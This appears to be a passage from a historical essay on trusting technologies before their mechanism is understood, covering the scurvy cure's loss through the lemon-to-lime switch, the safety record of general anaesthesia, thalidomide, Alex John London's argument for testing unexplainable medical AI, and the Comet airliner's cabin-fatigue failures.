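- a quart of cider a day
- elixir of vitriol, which is dilute sulphuric acid
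- vinegar
- half a pint of sea water
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with a sour tamarind drink
- two oranges and a lemon each a day

The fruit ran out after six days. One of the two men eating it was already fit for duty, and the other recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the rest. After a fortnight the cider drinkers were somewhat better and the others had barely changed.

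Lind tested each treatment on only two men, and he gave the sea water to the two sickest, which Wyatt's *James Lind and the Prevention of Scurvy* counts as a serious flaw. Wyatt also objects that no group went untreated, but Lind did compare the men whose treatments failed with other patients who had taken only a mild laxative or something for the chest. Some historians doubt that the trial took place, because the men don't appear on the ship's sick list.

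Scholars also disagree about how much of Lind's result was luck. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy* (1975), thinks Lind simply tried what ships' surgeons were using. If he had picked six remedies from John Wesley's popular medical handbook instead, all twelve men might have recovered and he would have learned little. Wyatt thinks Lind deliberately set two likely cures against four that he expected to fail. Lind gave no reasons for his choice, so nobody can settle this.

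Lind wrote that oranges and lemons were the most effective remedies at sea, but he continued to recommend others. He thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, made worse by damp, foul air and idleness, and didn't conclude that it was the lack of something in the fruit. The trial takes up four pages of his 450-page book. According to *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002), the trial looks decisive mainly to readers who already know about vitamin C, and Lind was baffled by the disease.

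### The concentrate

Fresh fruit rots at sea, so Lind proposed a concentrate called "rob". The cook was to stand a bowl of strained juice in nearly boiling water for several hours, until the juice thickened to a syrup, and then bottle it. Lind promised this would keep the virtues of the fruit "entire for years". He seems to have assumed that the heating removed only water.

When Hughes followed the recipe, 25 oranges gave 800 ml of juice containing about 0.38 grams of vitamin C. Heating reduced the juice to 80 ml of syrup and destroyed half the vitamin C. After 28 days in storage, only 13 per cent of the original vitamin C was left. Wyatt replied that rob was so compact that, even after a month, a barrel of it would have held about seven times as much vitamin C as a barrel of fresh oranges. But, as Hughes pointed out, scurvy appears after 90 to 200 days at sea, and by then the rob would have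 had almost no vitamin C left. Captain Cook, among others, tried rob and thought little of it.

This makes the Navy's delay look less stupid than it does in most accounts. Tröhler notes that its medical board received a great many proposals, and that the form of citrus Lind recommended for long voyages didn't work well. The board preferred malt wort, an unfermented malt drink, because it was cheap, kept well and fit a theory that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction. Cook praised it after his voyage of 1772–75, on which he lost nobody to scurvy. But he had also collected fresh vegetables at every landing, and neither he nor his supporters could separate the effects of the wort and the vegetables.

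In the 1790s, HMS *Suffolk* sailed to Madras with a daily issue of lemon juice for every man and arrived after 23 weeks without scurvy. Chick dates the voyage to 1794, while Tröhler describes a fleet making it in 1793, in 19 weeks. Gilbert Blane, a doctor who had joined the medical board, used the result to persuade the Admiralty to adopt lemon juice in 1795. The standard ration became an ounce of juice a day, with sugar, starting after two weeks at sea. According to the blog Idle Words (2010), the order for all ships on foreign service came in 1799.

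In 1780 the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 men with scurvy. From 1806 to 1810 it admitted two. These figures come from one hospital and don't give a rate for the fleet, but a change in the number of sailors can't explain so large a drop.

### From lemons to limes

The Navy now had a cure but little knowledge of why it worked, which Mokyr would call a very narrow epistemic base. The common guess was that the acid cured scurvy. In August 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that crystals of citric acid had cured it as well as the best fresh fruit. They can't have, because citric acid isn't vitamin C. There was already evidence against the acid theory, since Lind had given his patients sulphuric acid, vinegar and sour tamarind water, and none of them had helped.

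Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. The BBC's *James Lind* attributes the change to the acidity theory and to the lower price of limes from a new British plantation. The Antarctic Heritage Trust's *Lime Juice Nodules* also mentions a belief that the more acidic fruit would work better. Chick emphasises that people called both juices "lime juice", so a purchaser could switch fruits without rewording the order. Price may have been reason enough for the change, and the theory and the shared name may have kept anyone from worrying about it.

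The processing had become worse too. Secular Solstice's *Cycles Of Scurvy*, a speech that retells the popular version of the story, describes juice standing for long periods in open tanks and then running through copper tubing. Air destroys vitamin C, and copper speeds up the process.

None of this caused an obvious disaster, because ships had become faster and sailors ate better ashore. Scurvy takes months to develop, so a crew that reaches port in six weeks will not get it, even if the remedy it carries is useless. The Navy's remedy therefore still seemed to work, although its ships no longer needed one on most voyages.

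### The Nares expedition

In May 1875 Sir George Nares sailed for the North Pole with 120 men in HMS *Alert* and HMS *Discovery*. They spent the winter in the ice, on a varied diet with an ounce of lime juice a day. In April 1876 sledging parties set out, hauling more than 100 kilos per man, and the men soon began to collapse. By late June only nine of the 53 men aboard the *Alert* were fit for duty, according to the Scott Polar Research Institute's *British Arctic Expedition 1875-6*. Nares gave up the attempt and took the expedition home.

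An Admiralty committee blamed him for sending out the sledges without lime juice. Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee*, the record of a House of Commons debate, shows why many people found this convincing. Fifty-eight of the sixty cases were among the sledging parties, who had almost no vegetables and no juice except a few bottles that one officer took.

But figures from the same debate count heavily against the committee's finding. Scurvy appeared in the northern party after about ten days, in the eastern party after 17 and in the western party after 27. That is much too soon for healthy men, so they must have been short of vitamin C before they left the ships, where they had been drinking lime juice all winter and a double ration just before setting out. The heavy work probably only exposed the deficiency. Nares had at first suspected that his men already had the disease when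 they set out, which was closer to the truth than the committee's finding. The outbreak should have discredited lime juice, but it became an argument for carrying more of it. Lyon Playfair, the chemist and MP who opened the debate, urged the Admiralty to try Lind's concentrated juice, in lozenges.

### Poisoned meat

Others drew the opposite conclusion and stopped trusting lime juice. On the Jackson–Harmsworth expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97, a party that ate plenty of fresh bear meat stayed healthy without the juice. The ship's crew drank it every day but ate tinned and salted meat, and they got scurvy. Frederick Jackson, who led the expedition, and Vaughan Harley argued that tainted meat was poisoning people.

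The observations behind the tainted-meat theory were good, but they fit equally well with the fact that fresh meat contains something that tinned meat and preserved lime juice lack. Robert Falcon Scott's two Antarctic expeditions, in 1901 and 1910, chose their food based on the theory. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died, though that is her inference. Almroth Wright, a prominent bacteriologist, even proposed that too much acid in the blood caused scurvy, although acid had earlier been credited with curing it.

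Calling the cure "lost" is therefore a slight exaggeration. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical journal's note, still describes faith in fresh vegetables and lime juice as orthodox. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, finds two main competing theories, that scurvy was caused by a missing food and that it was caused by a poison. People still knew that fresh food helped, but they had lost a reliable way to carry its benefit to sea and couldn't explain why the usual one had failed.

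### Guinea pigs

The physician Johann Bachstrom published the right idea in 1734, when he wrote that scurvy came solely from a lack of fresh vegetables. But nobody could rule out the competing explanations until someone could produce the disease on purpose.

Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich did that in 1907. The Norwegian government had asked Holst to investigate a disease among sailors that doctors called "ship beriberi". He and Frølich fed guinea pigs nothing but cereals, and the animals developed loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones, much like human scurvy. Fresh cabbage or fruit juice prevented it. Guinea pigs were a lucky choice, because rats, for example, make their own vitamin C and would have stayed well.

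Holst and Frølich then found that drying vegetables or cooking them for a long time destroyed most of the protection, but that sorrel and fruit juices lost less of it because they were acidic. So acid did matter, because it preserved the active substance. That substance also passed through a fine membrane, which meant its molecules were small.

During the First World War, scurvy broke out among British troops in the Middle East who were receiving lime juice. Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London gave guinea pigs measured amounts of different foods to find the smallest daily dose that protected them. The lime figure below is the lemon dose multiplied by four, because they found that lime juice was a quarter as strong.

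| Food | Daily dose that protects a guinea pig |
|---|---|
| Raw cabbage | 1.5 g |
| Fresh lemon juice | 1.5–2.5 g |
| Raw swede juice | 2.5 ml |
| Fresh lime juice | about 6–10 g |
| Raw carrot juice | about 20 ml |
| Army and Navy preserved lime juice | no measurable protection |

*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), the Lister team's report, includes an experiment on a single monkey. The animal developed severe scurvy on 5 ml of fresh lime juice a day, and the same amount of lemon juice cured it.

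A rough calculation shows why the fourfold difference between lemon and lime juice mattered. Hughes's orange juice contained 48 mg of vitamin C per 100 ml. If the Navy's lemon juice was about as strong, a daily ounce gave a sailor about 14 mg, a little more than the 5 to 10 mg a day that protects against scurvy. An ounce of fresh lime juice would have given him about 3.5 mg, and preserved juice much less.

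Alice Henderson Smith, a member of the team, searched the Admiralty's records and found that the navy had switched from lemons to limes. HMS *Investigator*, which went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, had stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two years, while Nares had taken lime juice. The comparison isn't perfect, since scurvy was common among the Arctic search ships of the 1850s, but it agrees with the animal tests.

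Most experts accepted by about 1920 that scurvy was a deficiency disease, according to Guly. That was about 125 years after the Navy adopted lemon juice. A few held out until chemists had isolated the missing substance, vitamin C. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated it at Cambridge in 1928 without knowing that it was the vitamin, and in 1932 his laboratory and Charles Glen King's in Pittsburgh showed that it was.

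### Which changes matter

The Navy had proved its remedy with lemons. It then changed the fruit and the way it handled the juice, and each change looked harmless because the juice was still sour. Officials might have been more careful if they had had no theory at all, because the acidity theory gave them a reason to treat two different juices as the same.

Nobody can retest a remedy after every change of supplier, tank or pipe. But people who know that heat, air and copper destroy its active ingredient can tell which changes need a test. This is probably the most useful thing that understanding the mechanism adds to a practice that already works.

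A trial like Lind's could also have saved the cure. If anyone had thought in 1860 to give lemon juice to half of a group of scurvy patients and lime juice to the other half, the results would have shown that the limes were inferior. The knowledge that did save the cure was modest too. The Lister team could rank foods and condemn the Navy's juice fourteen years before anyone knew which molecule they were measuring.

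A correct explanation of one danger can also lead people to overlook another. In the late nineteenth century, parents and dairies began heating babies' milk to kill germs. Heating also destroyed the little vitamin C in the milk, and scurvy in infants became more common as sterilisation improved. Nobody had discovered vitamin C yet, and nobody could have predicted the harm from germ theory alone.

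Once researchers could measure vitamin C, they could make the long-lasting lemon concentrate that Lind had promised. In 1930–31 Augustine Courtauld, a member of a British expedition to Greenland, spent seven months eating mostly food without vitamin C, along with a dessertspoonful of concentrated lemon juice a day. He came home in perfect health, and the leftover juice had kept its full strength.

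## General anaesthesia: trusted since 1846 without a settled mechanism

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's neck. It was the first public demonstration of ether anaesthesia, and anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand still mark the date (ANZCA Bulletin, 2025). Surgeons in Europe took up ether within months. Nobody has fully explained how general anaesthesia works, yet it has become one of the safer parts of hospital care, which makes it the strongest case in this report for trusting a technology without an explanation.

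Anaesthesia was not safe at first. Doctors began using chloroform in November 1847. Less than three months later, fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener inhaled it so that a doctor could remove a toenail, and she died two minutes after he began. According to APSF (1999), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the doctor had no monitor except perhaps a finger on her pulse, and no effective way to revive her. *Patient Safety in Anesthesiology* puts the early death rate at 1 in 2,000 to 2,500 for chloroform and 1 in 25,000 for ether. Those counts were enough to show that ether was safer, though many British doctors went on using chloroform into the twentieth century.

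Doctors also argued about how chloroform killed. A commission in Hyderabad concluded in 1889 that it always stopped the breathing first, so nobody needed to watch the pulse. Without knowing how chloroform causes unconsciousness, the physician Goodman Levy showed in 1911 that light chloroform anaesthesia could send cats' hearts into fibrillation, a quivering that pumps no blood. His finding fits sudden deaths like Greener's much better than the commission's conclusion does.

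### The olive oil rule

The first serious theory of how anaesthetics work came from Hans Meyer in 1899 and Charles Overton in 1901. Meyer used olive oil to stand for the fatty substances in brain cells, and tested his drugs on tadpoles. The tadpole work was imprecise and subjective, according to *Effect of Local and General Anesthetics on Interfacial Water*, but both men found that the better a substance dissolves in oil, the less of it is needed to anaesthetise an animal.

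Modern figures show how good the rule is. Anaesthetists measure the potency of a gas by its MAC, the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts them. The oil/gas coefficient, $\lambda$, is how many times more concentrated the substance becomes in oil than in the gas above it. The rule is then

$$\text{MAC}\times\lambda\approx\text{constant}$$

The table uses rounded textbook values.

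| Anaesthetic | MAC (% of one atmosphere) | $\lambda$ | Product (atmospheres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methoxyflurane | 0.16 | 970 | 1.6 |
| Halothane | 0.75 | 224 | 1.7 |
| Isoflurane | 1.15 | 91 | 1.0 |
| Sevoflurane | 2.0 | 47 | 0.9 |
| Nitrous oxide | 104 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Although the potencies differ about 650-fold, the products differ by less than a factor of two. The MAC of nitrous oxide is above 100 per cent because the gas is too weak to stop patients moving on its own at ordinary pressure. Patients stop moving when the drug reaches roughly the same concentration in their fat, whichever drug it is.

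This is an excellent empirical law, but the obvious explanation for it was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* reconstructs the reasoning: the outer membrane of a nerve cell is made largely of fat, so anaesthetics must work by dissolving in it and changing its properties. Later versions of the theory proposed different changes. *General Anesthetics* describes one in which the bulky molecules make the membrane swell, and others that involved its thickness or elasticity.

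Evidence slowly built up against the idea that anaesthetics work by altering cell membranes. Most experiments that found an effect on membranes used far higher concentrations than any patient receives. A fever also makes membranes more fluid, but it doesn't cause anaesthesia. Some oily substances should be anaesthetics under this theory but aren't. Several anaesthetics, including isoflurane, come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in ordinary oil. *Inhaled Anesthetics* reports that one form acts more strongly than the other on certain receptors, although the difference is smaller in living animals than in the laboratory.

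### A firefly enzyme and a mutant mouse

The rule showed only that anaesthetics act somewhere greasy, and proteins have greasy pockets too. In *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984), Nicholas Franks and William Lieb tested one such protein, luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. They purified it so that no membrane was present, then measured the concentration of each anaesthetic that halved its activity. Over a 100,000-fold range of potencies, these concentrations were essentially the same as those that anaesthetise animals. The anaesthetics competed with luciferin, the enzyme's fuel, for a pocket that could hold one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one.

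Luciferase, a protein tested with no fat present, had reproduced the main evidence for the fat theory. It has nothing to do with human consciousness, so the experiment didn't identify the real target, but it removed the reason for insisting that anaesthetics act on membranes. The experiment also needed no new instrument, and Issaku Ueda had already published on the effects of ether and halothane on firefly light in 1965. Ten years after the luciferase paper, Franks and Lieb (1994) wrote in *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia* that anaesthetics clearly act directly on proteins, and perhaps on only a small number of them.

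The leading candidate for the mechanism was the GABA-A receptor, a channel in the membrane of nerve cells. A chemical messenger called GABA opens it, which makes the cell less likely to fire, and many anaesthetics strengthen this effect. *General anesthetic actions in vivo strongly attenuated by a point mutation* (Jurd, Arras and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this matters in living animals, using mice with a single altered amino acid in β3, one component of the receptor. Zeller, Arras and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABA_A receptors*, bred the mutation into two further strains. Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, stopped ordinary mice from pulling back a hind foot for seven to nine minutes. Neither etomidate nor propofol, now a standard drug for putting patients to sleep, ever did so in the mutants.

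That is an unusually clean causal test for biology, but other results complicate it. Mutant mice given etomidate still lost the ability to roll back onto their feet, though for only a third to a half as long as ordinary mice. Propofol impaired memory equally in mutant and ordinary mice. Inhaled anaesthetics were only slightly less potent in the mutants, which needed 16 per cent more enflurane and 21 per cent more halothane, according to Liao, Sonner and colleagues in *β3-containing gamma-aminobutyric acidA receptors are not major targets*. So the receptor explains most of one effect of two drugs, and "anaesthesia" turns out to be several effects that can be altered separately.

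### What nobody can explain in 2026

The search for a main target has since become harder to defend. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (Kale, Goldstein and Pandit, 2026) pooled measurements from 310 laboratory studies. Propofol is the textbook example of a drug that works through GABA-A receptors. It reaches half its maximum effect on the most common of these at 5.4 micromolar, but does so at only 3.1 on one nicotinic receptor and 4.2 on a channel called HCN1. Nearly all the other anaesthetics are just as unselective. The most selective drugs tend to be those that anaesthetists rarely or never use alone for a long operation. Also, no single genetic change has made an animal immune to anaesthesia.

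Kale and colleagues conclude that each drug works by disturbing many targets a little, just as several slightly faulty parts can together stop a car. They also propose a way to test whether a single receptor is responsible, which is to combine a drug that acts on it fully with one that acts on it only partly. If that receptor is responsible, the combination should produce less anaesthesia than the full-acting drug alone. Halothane and isoflurane do compete in this way at one potassium channel, but their effects add up in whole animals, which is evidence against that channel being responsible for anaesthesia.

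Other specialists still disagree about where anaesthetics act. *General anesthetic modulation of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel explored with simulations*, from May 2026, treats the family of channels that includes the GABA-A receptor as the main target. Membrane explanations have also regained some support. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* describes evidence that chloroform and isoflurane dislodge an enzyme from fatty patches of the membrane, which eventually opens a potassium channel. In *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*, the historian Perkins-McVey (2026) says the lipid theory is still the most influential account apart from protein hypotheses.

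Research on brain circuits has given a clearer picture of how anaesthetics change the brain's activity without silencing it. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that under propofol the basic auditory and visual networks keep much of their connectivity, while connections among higher regions weaken. One promising place to look is a type of large neuron in layer 5 of the cortex, which receives feedback from other regions at the far tips of its branches. Strong stimulation of those tips makes the cell fire in an awake mouse but not in an anaesthetised one. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* links the drug's effect on these cells to a potassium channel, the same target where Kale and colleagues found sevoflurane most potent.

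That is a plausible link between a molecule and a circuit, but nobody can say how much each molecular effect contributes. At a clinical dose propofol might inhibit one channel by 20 per cent and another by 8 per cent, and the smaller effect could be the one that matters. Nobody can say how these changes add up to a loss of consciousness either. *Perioperative Cerebral Metabolism in Patients Under General Anaesthesia With Sevoflurane or Propofol*, from October 2026, still describes that process as not well understood. Volunteers who had been completely unresponsive under ketamine later reported vivid experiences, so unresponsiveness under anaesthesia isn't always the loss of consciousness that doctors had assumed. The lag between the first use of anaesthesia and an explanation of it is 180 years so far.

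### How it became safe anyway

Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients who had anaesthetics at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death per 1,560 patients to anaesthesia. They estimated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952, and called it a major public health problem.

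*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. The table gives deaths due to anaesthesia alone, per million, with countries grouped by the United Nations' human development index.

| Period | All countries | More developed | Less developed |
|---|---|---|---|
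| Before the 1970s | 357 | 357 | no data |
| 1970s–80s | 52 | 32 | 101 |
| 1990s–2000s | 34 | 25 | 141 |

Mortality fell by about 90 per cent even as patients became sicker and frailer. Most of that fall came while the membrane theory of anaesthesia still prevailed. Less developed countries are the closest thing to a control group. Their anaesthetists could read the same journals and often used the same drugs, but mortality there did not decline. Some of the gap may arise because more of their patients had injuries or advanced disease, and there are few studies from these countries. Even so, better theory cannot explain why mortality fell only in developed countries.

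Recent figures are lower again. *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), by the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, reports 164 anaesthesia-related deaths in about 10.5 million anaesthetics given in Australia from 2018 to 2020, or 1 in 63,999. Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory supplied no data. Anaesthesia alone caused 30 of the deaths, or about 1 in 350,000 anaesthetics. Only 4 per cent of those who died were healthy or nearly healthy patients.

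Several changes probably made anaesthesia safer. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at the Massachusetts General Hospital, began collecting anaesthetists' accounts of mishaps and near misses, as aviation safety researchers had done with pilots. He attributed 82 per cent of the 359 preventable incidents in his 1978 study to human error, such as swapping two syringes or not noticing that a breathing tube had come loose. Manufacturers built connectors that fit only the right gas and alarms for disconnected tubes. Hospitals affiliated with Harvard adopted minimum monitoring standards in the mid-1980s, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national ones in 1986. These required that a qualified person stay in the room throughout and that breathing and circulation be checked regularly. Two instruments soon became routine. The pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to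 estimate the oxygen in the blood. The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows within seconds if a tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe.

Training improved over the same period. In ANZCA's latest figures, a specialist was involved in more than 90 per cent of the fatal cases, so inexperience is no longer the usual problem. The college's summary, *Safety of Anaesthesia 2018 to 2020 report released* (2024), reports that failure to manage the airway caused none of the deaths due to anaesthesia alone, and credits training and modern airway tools.

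The effect of any one of these measures is hard to prove. Bainbridge and colleagues list likely causes, from better drugs to better teamwork, but the studies they pooled lacked the detail to test them. They also point out that the improvement began before the safety campaigns of the 1980s. A Danish-led trial published in 1993 assigned 20,802 patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with oximeters noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but complications and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial was very unlikely to detect a difference in deaths, because at a rate of 34 per million, anaesthesia alone would be expected to cause only about 0.35 deaths in each group.

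Incident reports give some indirect evidence for watching patients closely. In *Adult perioperative cardiac arrest*, an analysis of 684 cases, 29 per cent of patients died when their heart stopped during the anaesthetic, with an anaesthetist beside them, compared with 14 of 20 on ordinary wards. The ward patients may have been sicker, and the reports don't show whether that explains the difference.

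With all of these measures, anaesthetists made the drugs safe by applying a good understanding of the body. Nobody knew how the drugs removed consciousness, but by the 1970s doctors knew very well how anaesthesia killed patients: they stopped breathing, inhaled their stomach contents, or lost blood pressure. An oximeter is useful because doctors know that a brain without oxygen dies in minutes.

### Aspirin, thalidomide and the law of 1962

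The history of aspirin shows that discovering a drug's mechanism can explain its effects and help chemists design new drugs, but may not reveal the new drugs' risks. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. This helped explain two effects doctors had already seen. Aspirin can cause ulcers because some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, and a small daily dose can prevent heart attacks because a related substance helps blood to clot. The discovery also led chemists to design painkillers that spared the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, went on sale in 1999, but its maker withdrew it five years later because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The chemists had been right about the mechanism, but this risk was discovered only after patients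 took the drug.

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Its maker withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. Doctors found the danger by counting affected births, which they could do only after the harm was done, because nobody had properly tested the drug in pregnancy. Japanese researchers identified the protein it binds, cereblon, in 2010, 49 years after the withdrawal. Cereblon helps to mark other proteins for destruction, and thalidomide makes it mark the wrong ones. By 2010 doctors were already using the drug again, for leprosy and a blood cancer, under strict rules about pregnancy.

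The disaster pushed Congress to pass the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in 1962. Since 1938 American manufacturers had needed to show only that a drug was safe. The amendments also required them to show that it worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but they didn't have to explain how it worked. The labels of some approved drugs in the United States list the mechanism of action as unknown.

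### London's argument, and the replies

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, applied this tradition to AI. Critics had argued that doctors should not rely on a system that can't give reasons, because an expert ought to be able to justify a recommendation. London agreed that structural engineers can do that, since they have a nearly complete account of what makes a bridge stand up, but medicine has no such account. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure why it steadies mood, and experienced clinicians often can't explain how they reach a judgement about a particular patient.

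He then argued that explanations in medicine are often worse than useless. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers had good reasons to give beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but the people who took them got more cancer and died more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval, though each had a theory behind it. London concluded that careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

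His position is stricter than that phrase suggests. He wanted regulators to approve each system only for the exact tasks it had been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also called for tests on varied datasets, trials comparing patient outcomes with those under current practice, and continued checks after deployment.

The hardest case for London is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. That was true in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The network's developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needed care. That is right, but somebody has to notice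 what the model is predicting. A person who could see that asthma lowered the risk score would notice at once, while a hospital that relied on accuracy alone might have found out only from what happened to patients it had sent home.

Another weakness in the comparison with drugs is that AI products change. Chemists can check that today's propofol is the same molecule that earlier patients received, so evidence about it keeps accumulating. An AI company may replace its model within months under much the same name, and the old results then apply to a different product, as the Navy's did when it switched from lemons to limes. A hospital can partly address this by insisting on a frozen version, but the patients and records the model works on will still change.

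Clinical trials also sample the people whom doctors intend to treat, and that is what allows a small number of patients to stand for a large one. Suppose that $n$ patients take a drug and none suffers a certain harm. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. That falls to 5 per cent when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 patients are anaesthetised without a death, the risk of death is probably below 1 in 1,000. It would take about 88,000 patients without a death to conclude that the risk is probably below 34 per million. The calculation holds only if later patients resemble the first ones, and London admits that they often don't, even for drugs. An AI system that reads one kind of scan can come close to meeting this condition, but it is much harder to meet for a general model that people can ask anything, because nobody can list the possible questions in advance,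 let alone sample them.

An anaesthetist also gives the drug by degrees, watches the patient throughout, and can turn it off. But this supervision can miss a patient who is awake and unable to show it because of a muscle relaxant. A British audit published in 2014 found about one report of this for every 19,000 anaesthetics, while studies that question every patient afterwards find it in one or two per thousand. According to Kordas, none of the brain-wave measures that researchers examined tracked only conscious experience. So anaesthetists don't know the mechanism behind the harm they find hardest to detect. Many errors by AI systems are similarly hard to see, because a wrong diagnosis, for example, can look just like a right one.

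Some of London's critics reply that a preference for the accurate black box could be the lethal prejudice. They argue that accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret a system's output correctly and patients accept the advice, so a less accurate system that people can understand may do more good. Trials could test this claim, since it is about results. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that can't be explained.

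## The Comet airliner: safety tests that misled before crack growth could be calculated

London's case for trusting unexplained medical AI rests on thorough testing, but a test result applies only to things that resemble what was tested. The British company De Havilland had tested the cabin of its Comet, the first jet airliner, well beyond what any country required. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators could examine the wreckage of only one, and found that metal near a window had cracked after a small fraction of the flights that testing had suggested the cabin could withstand.

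### A century of broken axles

The cause was metal fatigue. Metal can break under a load that is applied many times, even if it could carry a much larger steady load. In 1842 a locomotive axle broke this way at Versailles and 60 people died. Schütz (1996), in *A History of Fatigue*, describes how August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, made the study of fatigue rigorous. Wöhler recalled that people had blamed vibration and even the earth's magnetism before they accepted that the axles were too weak.

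He first measured what axles went through in service, using a lever that scratched their bending onto a zinc plate over 22,000 km of travel. Then he built machines that loaded test pieces over and over until they broke. By 1870 he had found that the size of the swing in stress matters most, and that a steady pull on top of it shortens the metal's life further. In 1910 the American engineer Basquin, working mostly from Wöhler's numbers, wrote the relationship as

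$$\sigma_a=C\,N^{n}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is half the swing in stress, $N$ is the number of cycles to failure, and $C$ and $n$ are constants measured for each metal ($n$ is negative, so smaller swings allow longer lives). This is an empirical law, and a useful one, but it predicts only when a typical piece will break. An engineer could not use it to tell how close a particular axle was to breaking.

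*The Fracture of Metals under Repeated Alterations of Stress* (Ewing and Humfrey, 1903) showed how the damage begins, as seen under a microscope. After 40,000 reversals of stress, layers inside the crystals of polished Swedish iron had slid over one another and left fine lines, called slip bands. These grew into rough ridges as the sliding continued. But nobody could yet calculate how fast a crack would grow, or how long it could get before the part broke, so engineers relied on safety factors, inspections and replacing parts early.

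### A cabin tested to twice its working pressure

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, to be profitable. Its aluminium skin, less than a millimetre thick, held cabin air at 8.25 psi above the outside pressure, a difference roughly 50 per cent greater than usual.

According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to show no permanent distortion at one and a third times its working pressure, and designers had to allow for twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times working pressure and tested two large sections of it to twice working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which vetted British airliners, both believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would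 not fail from fatigue in service. The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952.

Specialists began to doubt this within months, and in June 1953 the Board proposed that cabins should also withstand 15,000 loadings at one and a quarter times working pressure. De Havilland went back to its front test section, which engineers had already loaded about 30 times to between one and two times working pressure, and 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure. They now pressurised it another 16,000 times, but only to working pressure. It cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in all. The margin looked ample because the company wanted 10,000 flights from each aircraft, and no Comet in service had yet made more than about 800.

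On 10 January 1954 the Comet registered as G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing 35 people. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board investigated the crash. They considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee decided that fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later G-ALYY broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. The misleading test had first reassured the designers about the cabin and then steered the investigators away from it.

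### The tank at Farnborough

The government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, whose director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole aircraft. His engineers took G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and put its cabin in a tank. They filled both with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a failing cabin would only tear, whereas with air it would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) says the engineers could simulate a two-hour flight in five minutes.

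After 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060, the cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window. (Withey and captions in the inquiry's own report put the total at 3,057.) Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before it spread suddenly. Strain gauges then showed that the stress at the edge of a window was about 43,000 psi at working pressure, two-thirds of the stress needed to break the metal. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but as an average over two or three inches of skin.

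That August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof. It had signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole, near the corner of a window that covered a radio aerial.

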